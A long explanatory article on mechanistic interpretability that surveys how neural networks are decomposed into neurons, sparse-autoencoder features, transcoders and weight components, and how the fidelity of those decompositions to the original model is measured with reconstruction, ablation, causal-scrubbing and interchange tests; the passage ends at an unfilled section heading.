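# Decomposition methods for explaining neural network internals and their fidelity to the original model

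## What a neural network can be split into

Decomposition methods explain a trained neural network by splitting it into parts small enough for a person to study one at a time. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from an automatic training process rather than a programmer. In a sense, the weights are already a complete account of the network. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, call this account a "perfect low-level description" and add that researchers still lack ways to get from it to the algorithm the network carries out.

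Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into three steps: split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. A poor split undermines the other two steps. A part that does several unrelated jobs has no short description, and if the parts only approximate the network, accurate descriptions of them may still be false of the network itself. Fidelity, or how closely a decomposition matches the original network, is therefore a concern.

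### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At each token's position, the model keeps a running sum of vectors called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every token that could come next.

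A layer has two halves. The attention half consists of several heads that work in parallel and carry information between positions: a head decides how much weight to give each earlier token and copies a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The other half, the MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), works on each position separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a block that receives the vector h adds this to the stream:

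Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands h into a vector that is typically four times as long. The function σ then acts on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of the resulting vector are the neurons. W₂ shrinks this vector back to the width of the stream, and b₁ and b₂ are constants.

Layers change the stream only by adding to it, so the stream at any depth equals the initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this to study small transformers that had attention but no MLP blocks. They multiplied out the matrices and rewrote the whole model as a sum of paths from input to output, many of which they could interpret directly. The method did not extend to MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a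 standard transformer's parameters, because the nonlinearity σ prevents their matrices from being multiplied together.

### Why the obvious parts disappointed

Researchers first tried splitting networks into layers, attention heads and neurons, because these are the parts that engineers built in. Neurons also had a precedent in neuroscience, where the "neuron doctrine" treats the single cell as the unit of the nervous system. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle.

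In language models such neurons seem to be rare. Most look polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as legal citations and cooking quantities. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which two distinct concepts must each drive the neuron to a high value, and changing that value must affect the model's behaviour on both. Attention heads are also polysemantic, according to Sharkey and colleagues. Whole layers are too coarse a unit because each does many things, but a single layer is also too small because some representations appear to spread over several.

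Much of the evidence about neurons comes from looking at the inputs that activate them most strongly, and people find patterns easily. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and others in which random directions in activation space produced coherent-looking patterns about as often as trained neurons did. A neuron's top-activating inputs are therefore weak evidence that it responds to a single concept, and equally weak evidence for any particular theory of why it doesn't.

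### Superposition

The leading theory, superposition, assumes that each feature (a property of the input that the network represents or uses) corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A 1,000-dimensional space has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

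In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress a list of made-up features x into a shorter vector Wx and then reconstruct the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). With five features, two dimensions and every feature nearly always active, the network kept the two most important features, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When they made the features sparse, so that each was usually zero, the network stored extra features in directions that were no longer all at right angles. A version without the ReLU never stored extra features.

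Shi and colleagues analyse a simple example in which three features, A, B and C, share two dimensions. Their directions are like clock hands at 12, 4 and 8, so each pair is 120 degrees apart. The readout of a feature is how far the stored vector points along that feature's direction. Every feature contributes −½ of its own strength to the readout of each of the others, and this unwanted contribution is called interference.

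| Active at strength 1 | Stored vector | Readouts of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.87, 0.5) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference and recovery is perfect. When two are active, both are recovered at half strength. When all three are active, the stored vector is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Superposition is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together.

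The two axes of this space are its neurons, and each responds to more than one feature. The vertical neuron takes the value 1 for A and −½ for B or C; the horizontal neuron takes the value 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Superposition thus makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. If two features lie along two perpendicular axes, rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, even though the features do not overlap. According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotation or other causes.

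### Storing a feature and computing one

A layer can store the features "this text is French" and "this text is a question" without the network computing the combined feature "this is a question in French". The combined feature requires an AND of the other two, and computing features takes far more room than storing them. Adler and Shavit put bounds on the difference in 2024, in work that Shi and colleagues review. If only a few yes-or-no features are active at once, a layer of width m can store a number of them that grows exponentially with m. But if a network of that width, with fixed depth and numerical precision, must be able to compute any chosen list of pairwise ANDs, the list can contain only on the order of m²/log m of them. This bound is for networks that can be set up to compute every such list, and one particular list may need much less room.

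Finding a feature in the activations does not show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Hänni and others that suitable random MLPs, without training, make every pairwise AND of their inputs readable by a simple linear measurement.

Good scores can also be misleading about what a network computes. In 2025 Braun and others trained a network of 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and others then found that the training task included an extra linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without it. The reported losses were correct, but the original explanation for them was probably wrong.

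### Which axes have meaning

A vector's coordinates depend on the choice of axes, and in most places inside a transformer that choice is arbitrary. For example, an engineer could rotate the residual stream by building a rotation into every matrix that writes to it and the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it. This would change all the coordinates but leave the model's outputs the same, apart from a minor effect of the normalisation step. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes its seventh coordinate more meaningful than any other direction. The output of an MLP block has no privileged basis either, because W₂ is an ordinary matrix and its result goes directly into the stream.

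σ acts separately on each neuron between W₁ and W₂, so rotating the axes of this space would change the function. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. The neurons are therefore called a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it. The choice of where to measure matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits, the subsets of units behind one behaviour, were about 100 times smaller among neurons than among the coordinates of the MLP output.

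Real residual streams do not quite match the theory that their axes are arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should have been spread thinly over all the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. When they trained versions with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the extreme coordinates vanished from the stream and performance was essentially unchanged, so the model does not seem to need them.

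### Five things to split

The most popular choice has been to split activations, the vectors a network computes on a given input. Older statistical tools such as principal component analysis cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, so they must miss features under superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit. It is a separate, wide network that learns to reconstruct each activation vector from a few of its many learned units, called latents. The SAE leaves the original layers unchanged and approximates only the vector at the chosen point. Sharkey and colleagues object that activations are the inputs and outputs of mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves. Researchers must work out separately how a layer turns one set of latents into the next.

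A transcoder instead approximates the layer's function. It takes an MLP block's input and learns to predict the block's output, again through a few latents. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Attention and the rest of the model can stay exact, but the transcoder replaces the block and doesn't preserve its internal steps. Researchers can correct the transcoder's output by adding an error node, a term equal to its difference from the block's output, but the error node itself is unexplained.

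A block can be split into its neurons without approximation. On every input, the block's output equals the sum of each neuron's value times its column of W₂, plus b₂. An explanation becomes approximate when a researcher keeps a few hundred neurons and replaces the rest with zeros or averages, or writes a one-line label for a neuron that has several functions.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weight matrices into simpler matrices that add up to the originals, up to a small training error, so the parts are components of the network's own weights. The claim that any single input needs only a few of these parts is approximate.

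The last option is to train a new network that is easier to decompose than the existing one, for example one whose weights are almost all zero. A researcher can then take the explanation directly from the network that runs, but it is uncertain how far that explanation applies to the ordinary models that people use. Sharkey and colleagues noted in 2025 that many attempts to train for interpretable activations had reduced performance, and that superposition had returned anyway.

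### Three kinds of fidelity

Three shop till programs can print the same bill by different procedures. The first adds up the prices one at a time, stores the subtotal, and then adds 10 percent tax. The second adds the tax to each price before summing, so it never stores the untaxed subtotal. The third multiplies each price by the number of items at that price, adds the products, and then applies the tax. It stores the same subtotal as the first program but computes it differently. Comparing bills cannot reveal this difference, but changing the running total partway through the items can. The first program's bill changes by a predictable amount, while the third program has no item-by-item running total to change.

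A decomposition has behavioural fidelity if the network gives nearly the same outputs when it runs on the parts. It has reconstruction fidelity if the parts add up to nearly the same internal activations as the original. Closely matching activations do not ensure closely matching outputs, because later layers can magnify small errors. Mechanistic fidelity is stricter than either, because it requires the parts to reach the output by the same intermediate steps as the original network.

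Learned substitutes can match a model's behaviour without following the same steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders whose latents read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. In a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit, these transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the model's behaviour.

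Shi and colleagues distinguish the claim that a network still behaves normally with the reconstruction in place from the stronger claim that the account is mechanistically faithful. For the stronger claim, they require the account to predict how the network's internals and outputs respond to changes that were not used to fit it. Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic evidence matters most where behavioural tests are not enough, such as when showing that a model lacks a capability or will stay safe on inputs unlike those tested. A decomposition with only behavioural fidelity is not much help in these cases, because it also relies on agreement over a finite set of inputs.

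## How fidelity to the original model is tested

The simplest tests of fidelity compare values from the original network with values from the decomposition. More demanding tests edit the network partway through a calculation and check a prediction about the effect. Most published scores come from the simple tests.

### Reconstruction

Suppose a decomposition rebuilds an activation vector h as ĥ. The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained:

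FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation vector, ‖·‖² is squared length, and E is an average over the tokens in a test set. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one that always returns h̄ scores 1. FVU means little without L0, here the number of parts active at once, because a decomposition with no limit on L0 can reach an FVU of 0 without simplifying anything.

Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much the network uses that direction. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates with variances 99 and 1. A reconstruction that reproduces the first exactly and replaces the second with its average has an FVU of only 0.01, but if later layers use only the second coordinate, it loses all the information they use.

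In real models, too, a part of an activation vector that holds little of its variance can affect the output more than the rest does. In a 2026 report that Shi and colleagues review, Gurnee and others isolated the part of a concept's activation vector that was most closely tied to the words the model was inclined to produce. This part held a median of 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. When they swapped it for the matching part of a second concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs on 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder. The models were proprietary and Shi and colleagues found no replication, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

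A low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) does not show that a decomposition has found the right parts, since many different sets of vectors can add up to the same activations.

### Behaviour after substitution

To test behavioural fidelity, researchers put ĥ into the network in place of h, run the remaining layers and compare the outputs. For a language model the standard measure is cross-entropy loss:

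CE = −E[log p(actual next token)]

The fidelity score is the rise in cross-entropy loss when the decomposed version is substituted for the original, CE(substituted) − CE(original). In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire split the weights of a small language model into parts. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when they randomly weakened the parts that seemed unimportant for each input. This rise of 0.13 means that the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token fell by about 12 percent.

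Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the substitute gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the first token is correct. The loss is the same for both. KL divergence compares the whole distributions, P from the original and Q from the substitute:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log[P(t)/Q(t)]

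The sum is over all tokens t and comes to 0.22 in this example. It is zero only if the two distributions match exactly. KL divergence also penalises a substitute that predicts text better than the original, as a test of fidelity should. Measuring the rise in loss does not, because improvements on some tokens offset damage on others.

Neither number has an obvious scale, so many papers report the share of loss recovered:

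Loss recovered = [CE(ablated) − CE(substituted)] / [CE(ablated) − CE(original)]

"Ablated" refers to the same network with the activation at that point removed. Shi and colleagues note that some studies remove it by setting it to zero and others by setting it to its average, so their scores are not comparable. In a hypothetical case where the original loss is 3.0 and the substituted loss is 3.3, the substitute recovers 96 percent if zeroing the activation raises the loss to 10, but only 85 percent if setting it to its average raises the loss to 5.

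Pretraining compute recovered, a harsher measure, is the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the substitute's loss. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, a loss of 2.72 corresponds to 82.4 percent of the training and a loss of 2.84 to 26.9 percent. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a difference of 0.01 in loss can correspond to almost a fifth of the compute. Few papers report this measure, and using it to compare two models assumes that they were trained about equally efficiently.

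These scores measure behavioural fidelity on a particular set of text, so a substitute that produces the same outputs through different steps will still do well on all of them.

### Scoring a circuit

Researchers use circuit tests to check the narrower claim that a small subset of a network's parts produces one particular behaviour. They do this by ablation, which removes a part's contribution by overwriting its value.

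A common test case is the subject-verb agreement benchmark, which Marks and others introduced and Arora and colleagues used for their work on neurons. Each example is an unfinished sentence paired with a counterfactual version in which the noun that governs the verb has changed number. There are four templates:

| Template | Original and correct verb | Counterfactual and correct verb |
|---|---|---|
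| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

The measure m is a logit difference. A logit is the model's raw score for a token, before the model converts its scores into probabilities, and m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to rank the parts of the model by their estimated effect on m. They kept the k highest-ranked parts as the circuit C, and tested it on 40 other pairs. During the test they set every part outside the circuit to its average value. Two scores follow:

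Faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

M is the full model, ∅ is the model with every part ablated, and each m is an average over the test prompts. If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so the loss is larger than a score of 0.8 suggests. The drop from 4.0 to 3.3 roughly halves the odds in favour of the correct verb, from about 55 to 1 to about 27 to 1.

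For completeness, the researcher ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. If the result is 1.2, completeness is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. Despite the name, the ideal score is 0, because a complete circuit leaves nothing behind that can do the job. If the rest of the model had scored 3.0 instead, completeness would be 0.71 and the model would have a second way of choosing the verb that the circuit leaves out. (Attribution graphs for cross-layer transcoders have a completeness score too, but it is a different quantity.)

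"Faithfulness" in this formula is a kind of behavioural fidelity, but it is an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A circuit that scores 6 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half averages 4.0, which gives it a faithfulness of exactly 1 in the example above even if the full model scores 4.0 on every prompt. A score above 1 usually means that the circuit leaves out parts of the model that suppress the answer. Because m involves only two tokens, a circuit can also score well while the model's first choice is a third token.

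### What replaces a removed part

Every part of a running network has some value, so ablating a part means replacing its value with a different one. For example, a neuron might take the value 5 after a plural subject and 3 after a singular one. Later layers subtract 4 from this value and add the result to the plural verb's lead over the singular verb. The table shows the effect of ablating the neuron on a plural prompt.

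| Ablation | New value | Contribution to the plural verb's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 |
| Resample, from the singular counterfactual | 3 | −1 |

Zero ablation gives the neuron a value that it never takes and pushes the model strongly towards the wrong verb. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Mean ablation removes the information about number, but the neuron never takes the mean value, 4, either. Resample ablation uses a real value from another input, but that value carries information too, in this case the opposite answer. Resampling therefore tests whether the circuit can outweigh evidence for the wrong verb, while mean ablation only tests whether it can produce the right verb without help from the ablated parts.

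Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that increases the model's loss the least. Some researchers add random noise to the input instead of editing individual components.

The choice of ablation method affects published results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-tested a well-known circuit for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Resampling activations gave lower faithfulness scores than averaging them, and the difference was statistically significant for ablating whole nodes but not for ablating the connections between them. Averaging over more prompts also raised the score. A faithfulness score therefore depends on both the circuit and the ablation method, and two papers' scores are comparable only if both match.

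### Removing parts in every combination

Circuit tests usually remove everything outside the circuit at once, which is a weak test of whether those parts are unimportant. Suppose two parts contribute +5 and −5 to a logit and the rest of the network contributes 4, for a total of 4. Removing both parts leaves the logit at 4, but removing only the first changes it to −1, and removing only the second changes it to 9. The network depends on both parts, even though removing them together makes them look irrelevant.

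Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme case. For each training input, someone could invent a separate component that reproduces the right output by itself, then label all the other components unimportant on that input. The resulting lookup table passes the joint test perfectly, even though someone could build it without looking inside the network.

A stricter rule is that a researcher should be able to remove the unimportant parts in any combination, fully or partially. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) applies this rule by assigning each part a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, on each input. Multiplying each part by any number between its g and 1 should barely change the output. A part with g = 1 therefore has to stay at full strength, while a part with g = 0 can take any strength from zero to full.

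There are too many combinations to try them all, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* picks the strengths at random. Random strengths would quickly expose the +5 and −5 pair, but they tend to miss failures that occur only when many strengths line up. With 100 such pairs, random strengths produce a typical error of about 20, because most of the errors cancel out. The worst case, which keeps every +5 and removes every −5, produces an error of 500. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also use an optimisation algorithm to search for the most damaging combination, both when testing their decomposition and when training it.

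Bushnaq and colleagues show how the result depends on the test, using the prompt "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", their model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. They found a circuit of six parts that raised this to 0.895 when it ran alone and to 0.969 when the other parts were present at random strengths. When the adversarial search set those strengths, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress pathways elsewhere in the model that favour other words. A circuit of 150 parts, selected to withstand the search, still gave "her" a probability of 0.443.

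The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says the paper's results cast some doubt on the circuits that most other methods find. The doubt seems reasonable, but the evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model. The paper's search can also set parts to partial strengths, which the claims made for most published circuits don't cover.

Passing the adversarial test is a matter of degree. For the whole decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320 steps, compared with about 67 when all of the model's weight matrices are set to zero. They do not think a decomposition should have to withstand unlimited search, because an adversary can exploit the small interference between unused parts to rule out decompositions that most people would accept. They have no firm answer on how much robustness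 is enough, but suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals a researcher is realistically going to make.

### Tests of the intermediate steps

An interchange intervention replaces one intermediate value with another, rather than removing something as the earlier tests do, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed explanation predicts.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps of neuron values that produce the result a proposed explanation predicts. For example, a researcher might propose that a certain group of neurons in a network that calculates shop bills holds the pre-tax subtotal. With 10 percent tax, a basket costing 40 before tax gives a bill of 44. The researcher runs the network on a second basket costing 60, records the values of those neurons, and pastes them into the first run. If the proposal is right, the bill becomes 66.

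Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. Asiaee (2026), in *Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification*, states the requirement for an exact match as:

τ(M_L^ω(I)(x)) = M_H^I(x)

M_L is the network, M_H is a simpler model that supposedly explains it, and x is an input. I is an edit to a variable in the simple model, such as "set the subtotal to 60", and ω(I) is the corresponding edit to the network. The function τ translates the network's state into the variables of the simple model. The equation requires two routes to agree: editing the network and then translating, or editing the simple model directly. It rarely holds exactly, so Asiaee averages the mismatch d over inputs and edits:

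Interventional risk = E_x E_I [ d( τ(M_L^ω(I)(x)), M_H^I(x) ) ]

If d is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, the interchange intervention accuracy is 1 minus this risk.

Interchange tests come much closer to testing mechanistic fidelity than behavioural tests do. Asiaee cites earlier work in which networks did well on behaviour but failed interchange tests. However, an interchange test covers only the variables that the researcher edits. For example, two tills that calculate the same subtotal in different ways would both pass a test that edits only the subtotal. The researcher also needs a candidate explanation and must locate each of its variables in the network. That search can go wrong if it is too flexible. Sutter and others proved in 2025 that, with powerful enough nonlinear translations between network and explanation, a researcher can match a network to practically any algorithm. High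 accuracy is therefore more convincing when the translation is simple and is tested on swaps that the researcher did not use to find it.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and others introduced in 2022, tests an explanation by replacing activations in ways that should not affect the model's performance if the explanation is correct. Suppose an explanation of subject-verb agreement is that one attention head carries only whether the subject is singular or plural. The researcher replaces the head's activation on "The parents" with its activation on another prompt with a plural subject. Parts of the network that the explanation treats as irrelevant receive their activations from randomly chosen prompts. The procedure then works backwards through the network, applying the same rule to the inputs of each part. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains, measured against a baseline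 with random inputs.

Causal scrubbing can catch an explanation that wrongly dismisses a part of the model or overlooks some of the information a part carries. But an explanation that treats every detail of every part as important permits no swaps, so it gets a perfect score. The score is also usually an average, so errors can cancel, as they do in circuit scores.

When a decomposition replaces a whole layer, researchers can compare how the two versions respond to small changes. The Jacobian J of a layer is the matrix of these responses: its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, considers a layer that returns the absolute value of each input separately. For the input (1, 1, 1) it returns (1, 1, 1). A substitute could get the same answer from a single unit that computes ReLU(x₁ +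 x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three outputs. On that input the two are indistinguishable by their outputs, but their Jacobians differ:

| | Jacobian at (1, 1, 1) | Output for (1, 1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer | each output depends on its own input | (1, 1, 0.5) |
| Substitute | each output depends on all three inputs | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

Olah proposes penalising the squared difference between the two matrices during training:

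‖J_original − J_substitute‖²

Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would take a great deal of compute. Multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector v and comparing the results takes much less, and on average it gives the same quantity as comparing the full Jacobians, up to a constant.

Olah presents the idea as preliminary and expects that matching the Jacobian exactly is the wrong target. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, its Jacobian contains one large response that matters and nine small ones that are side effects of superposition. A substitute's match can also be improved artificially by adding units that change the Jacobian but contribute almost nothing to the output.

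### Whether fidelity is more than prediction

An explanation that captures the network's real steps should also hold on inputs that researchers didn't use to find it. The test is stronger when the new inputs differ more from the original ones. The 40 test pairs in the agreement benchmark follow the same templates as the 300 training pairs, so passing on them is fairly weak evidence. The six-part circuit for "The princess lost her crown" also predicted "her" correctly for "The lady lost her crown", although it had failed the adversarial test badly.

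Some researchers think fidelity means only that a decomposition correctly predicts the original model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes transcoders that replaced a two-step Boolean circuit with one-step shortcuts. In the online discussion of the study, one reader asked for inputs on which the substitute and the original gave different answers, and cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The toy model had just 16 possible inputs, all made of +1s and −1s, so the reader suggested trying other numbers.

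Lange, replying for the study, liked the proposed test but did not accept it as a definition of fidelity. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. No input would distinguish them, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other. On this view, a one-layer substitute for a two-step model is unfaithful even if it is right on every possible input, because the substitute is meant to show how the original solves the task.

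Much of the disagreement goes away if "prediction" includes predicting the effects of edits. Overwriting a running total would reveal the difference between the two multiplying models, as it does with the shop tills. People who only vary the inputs can reasonably ignore this difference, but it matters to anyone who wants to change one step in a model or monitor an intermediate value as a sign of what the model is about to do.

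### Two controls

A decomposition can pass many of these tests because of the method that produced it. One control that helps detect this is to train the decomposition again on the same network from a different random starting point and check whether the same parts appear. If the parts are directions, a researcher can pair each direction u from one run with its closest counterpart v in the other and calculate their cosine similarity, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The score is the share of pairs above a threshold such as 0.8.

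Scores that compare directions across two runs should be reported with the matching rule, because letting several directions in one run share a counterpart in the other gives a higher score than one-to-one matching. Shi and colleagues describe both rules in studies that compare learned directions with known ones, and they warn against treating the results as a common recovery rate.

If two runs of a decomposition method produce different features, neither set can be the unique list of the network's features, although both may still be useful. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it appears, because the runs have the same training objective and may all learn the same shortcut if that objective rewards it.

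Scores also vary when researchers repeat an evaluation on the same dictionary. In a 2026 audit that Shi and colleagues review, Chanin found that the typical variation ranged from 0.2 percent of the score for some measures to 23 percent for another. Chanin estimates that two single measurements must differ by nearly four times the measure's standard deviation for the difference to be reliable.

The other control uses random weights in place of trained ones, for instance by applying the whole method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In a study of models trained on chess games, Karvonen and others trained simple classifiers to predict facts about the board from the models' activations. For the right to castle, the classifiers scored 0.89 even on a network with random weights, because that right correlates with the move number and the format of the transcript. The same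 score on a trained network would be weak evidence that the network had learned to track castling rights.

To check what a measure shows about a decomposition, researchers can keep the trained network and fix part of the decomposition at random values. On several common measures, sparse autoencoders with such random parts score almost as well as fully trained ones. Shi and colleagues caution that the rest of the autoencoder still learns in these experiments. The small gap therefore limits how much those measures can show about the learned directions. Other tests do separate trained directions from random ones, such as editing a few latents to reproduce a specific change in behaviour.

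## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

To build a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers choose one point in a trained model, often the residual stream at a particular layer, and record the activation vector there for every token in a large body of text. They then train the SAE to reconstruct these vectors, hoping that each latent will represent a single feature.

### From activation to latents and back

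An encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list of latent values z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic version as:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Subtracting b_dec centres the activations. Each row of W_enc measures how far the result points in one direction, b_enc sets how far it has to point before the latent switches on, and the ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent that is still positive adds its own column of W_dec to the output, multiplied by the latent's value. These columns are the candidate feature directions. Training adjusts the weights to minimise:

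Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The last term is the L1 penalty, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latent values and λ sets the penalty's strength. It is used in place of L0, the number of active latents, because L0 changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training.

The three clock-hand features from the discussion of superposition make a small example. A, B and C point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock in a two-dimensional space. Suppose an SAE has found exactly these directions, uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, and has biases of zero. With λ = 0.1, its losses are:

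| Active at strength 1 | h | z | ĥ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A and B | (0.87, 0.5) | ½, ½, 0 | (0.43, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

Training would move slightly away from the first row, because the total is lower if the latent for A is 0.95 instead of 1. The squared error would then be 0.0025 and the penalty 0.095, for a total of 0.0975. The L1 penalty therefore biases latent values downwards, an effect known as shrinkage.

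### Repairs to the basic design

Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and others introduced in 2024, reduce shrinkage by splitting the encoder in two. One part determines which latents are on, and the other sets their values. The penalty applies only to the first part. Shi and colleagues report that at many points in the tested models, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for the same fidelity. Most of the gain seems to have come from better directions, and only a small part from removing shrinkage. Human raters who didn't know which kind of SAE a latent came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

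TopK SAEs keep the k largest latent values for each token and set the rest to zero. They need no L1 penalty, so they avoid shrinkage, and researchers can choose L0 directly. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than the basic design at the same L0, and about as well as Gated SAEs. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of latents died, meaning that they stopped activating during training. The team cut this to 7 percent in their largest SAE by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead latents to predict what the live ones missed.

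TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, whether it is a full stop or a difficult technical term. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead, so with an average of 50 latents per token, one token might use 20 and another 80.

JumpReLU SAEs also let the number of active latents vary, by giving each latent its own learned threshold θ. Values above θ pass through unchanged, and all others become zero. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.6 stays at 0.6, whereas a ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would shrink it to 0.1. When Gao and colleagues replaced TopK with a fixed threshold after training, reconstruction was equally good when L0 stayed below its training value, but worse when L0 exceeded it. Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU.

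Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs where the general one should fire. They train nested dictionaries together. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on, so later latents can't make up for gaps in the earlier reconstructions. In Gemma 2 2B, this reduced one measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, but lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

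Reconstruction alone is not enough to rank these designs. In a 2026 study that Shi and colleagues review, Korznikov and others made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) among their latents. In the same setting, TopK found 99.9 percent of the directions and Matryoshka found 0.03 percent. When some features occurred much more often than others, as they probably do in language, the designs recovered between 7 and 43 percent of the directions.

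### What the reconstruction leaves out

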